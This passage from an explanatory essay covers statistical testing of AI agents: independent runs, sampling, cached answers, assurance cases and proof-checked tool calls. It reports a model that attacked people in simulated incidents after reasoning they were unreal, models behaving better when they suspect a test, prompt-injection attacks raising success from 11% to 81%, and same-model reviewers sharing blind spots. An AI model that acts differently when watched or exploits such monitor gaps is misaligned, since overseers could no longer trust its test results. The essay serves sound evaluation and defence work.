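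*AgentAssay* states the contract differently. In its version, k is a number of consecutive observations, p is the success rate they must exceed, and δ limits the agent's measured drift from its normal behaviour. Bhardwaj argues that a pass in AgentAssay certifies that the agent meets the contract, but this applies only to the restated version, so a pass does not show that the agent recovers from soft violations within k steps.

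### Three hundred runs that amount to ten

All these calculations treat runs as independent draws from one unchanging process. Suppose the company's 300 clean runs consist of ten claims, each repeated 30 times. If the agent always handles a given claim the same way, the company has only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

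For a fixed budget, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more tasks and fewer repeats. With n tasks and T attempts at each, the variance of the estimated success rate is

`σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)`

where σ_b² and σ_w² are again the variances between and within tasks. A budget of 400 runs fixes nT, so only the first term depends on how the tester divides them. If tasks differ five times as much as attempts do, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. Repeats are still the only way to learn whether the agent is steady on a particular task.

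Providers can also make runs look more consistent than they are. Bhardwaj notes that some providers store the answer to a request and return it when the request is repeated. Thirty repeats might then include only one real run.

The tasks have to resemble use as well. Say 95% of real claims are typed receipts, on which the agent breaks the rule in 0.5% of runs, and 5% are handwritten, on which it does so in 20%:

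`0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.5%`

A test with only typed receipts would give a third of the true rate, no matter how many receipts it included. Drawing test cases at random from real claims avoids this error until the claims change.

A model may also notice that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran simulated copies of the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that the situation is simulated. Conversely, a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse outside one.

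### When test results go out of date

These problems are severe for military planners. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions that agents weaken. These include the assumptions that testers can specify the system's inputs, that its behaviour is repeatable, and that evidence stays current. An agent that keeps a memory changes from week to week, even if nobody declares a change. Testers also have to judge whole runs, because variation carries over from step to step.

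Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't support a broad claim that such a system is safe. They consider narrower claims possible if the methods mature, for example about a bounded set of missions or a measured amount of variation between runs. Some of the evidence has to come from use, so somebody has to keep reviewing the decision to deploy. They reviewed methods and did not test an agent, but an office whose agent remembers last month's expense claims has the same difficulty.

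Deployment can supply far more runs than a test. If a company records no violations in a month of 10,000 runs, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.03%, assuming its checks would have caught any that occurred. The limit doubles to 0.06% if the checks catch only half of all violations, and if they catch none, the month's record is not evidence of a low rate.

### Why an attacker doesn't fit the sample

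In ordinary use, the violation rate is an average over the kinds of input the agent receives. An attacker looks for the worst one:

`ordinary use:  w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + w_3·v_3 + …`

`attacker:      max(v_1, v_2, v_3, …)`

Here w_i is how often an input of kind i arrives, and v_i is the agent's violation rate on it. A wording that always hijacks the agent and almost never arrives by chance barely changes the average violation rate, but it raises the maximum to 1.

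In CAISI's experiments, the strongest attack that came with the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK institute then developed attacks for this model using a random subset of the benchmark's office tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. More runs of the old attack would only have made the 11% estimate more precise. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, which they weren't designed for.

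Attackers can develop attacks on one model and use them on another. In the competition that CAISI analysed, attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, though not the other way round. Testers should therefore report an attack success rate together with details such as the number of attempts, the time spent and what the attackers knew. The AgentAssay experiments did not include deliberate attacks.

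### A failure nobody can undo

An error rate of 1% may be low enough for the expense agent. If it enters a wrong amount in 1% of 10,000 runs a month, the finance department has 100 amounts to correct. At ten minutes each, that takes about 17 hours, which may be less work than the agent saves.

The acceptable rate is much lower when a violation would destroy the company's only copy of its records. Suppose the managers will accept a 1% chance of one such loss in a year of 120,000 runs. The rate can then be no higher than about one in 12 million. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence, the company would need about 36 million runs without a violation, which would cost some $180 million at $5 each. The result still would not apply to runs involving an attacker or to a later model.

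For such a failure, the company has to remove the power to cause it or make the result reversible. Railway made the result reversible when it applied its 48-hour window to deletions requested by programs. A higher rate of deletion is tolerable under that change as long as somebody notices within 48 hours, even though the change didn't make agents less likely to delete a database.

When both the agent's behaviour and a check stand between a request and the harm, the chance of harm in one run is

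`P(harm) = P(agent tries) × P(check lets it through | agent tries)`

Suppose a company has a second copy of the same model review an agent's work, and each copy gets 10% of cases wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on 18,000 two-agent tasks. When they used two copies of one Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. At that rate, copies that are each wrong in 10% of cases are both wrong in about 9.5%, so the reviewer catches almost none of the agent's errors. Using a different model as the reviewer reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company brought no significant further reduction.

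A fixed rule doesn't share the model's blind spots. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes software that checks a proof before it admits a tool call. The paper proves that a running contract holds at every moment for any sequence of calls the agent requests. These include sequences an attacker would choose, which no sample of runs can cover. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the system around the agent, including that each operation has only the effects allowed by the proof's model of it.

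An assurance case, the format that Richard and colleagues use, sets out claims, the evidence for each and an argument that connects them. They also want evidence to have conditions under which it expires, and they want a named owner for the uncertainty that remains. For the expense agent, it might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Expires with |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay money into any account but the claimant's | A rule in the monitor, and a review of every route to the payment system | A new payment tool or a change to the rule |
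| On ordinary claims, it opens a file it shouldn't in at most 1% of runs | 300 clean runs on different claims, drawn at random from last quarter | A model update, new permissions or a new kind of claim |
| Staff correct wrong amounts before payday | A trial in which finance staff had to find planted errors | A change in staff or in the pay schedule |

The argument has to explain why each kind of evidence is enough for the conclusion it supports. A trial of the finance staff can support the last row because a wrong amount can be reversed. The first row relies on a rule because a payment to a thief may be irreversible. The 1% in the second row applies only to ordinary claims. If someone hides an instruction in a receipt, the rule on payments still holds, but the company doesn't know how often the agent would open the wrong files. If some files on the shared drive must never reach the agent,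 the company has to block the agent's access to them.
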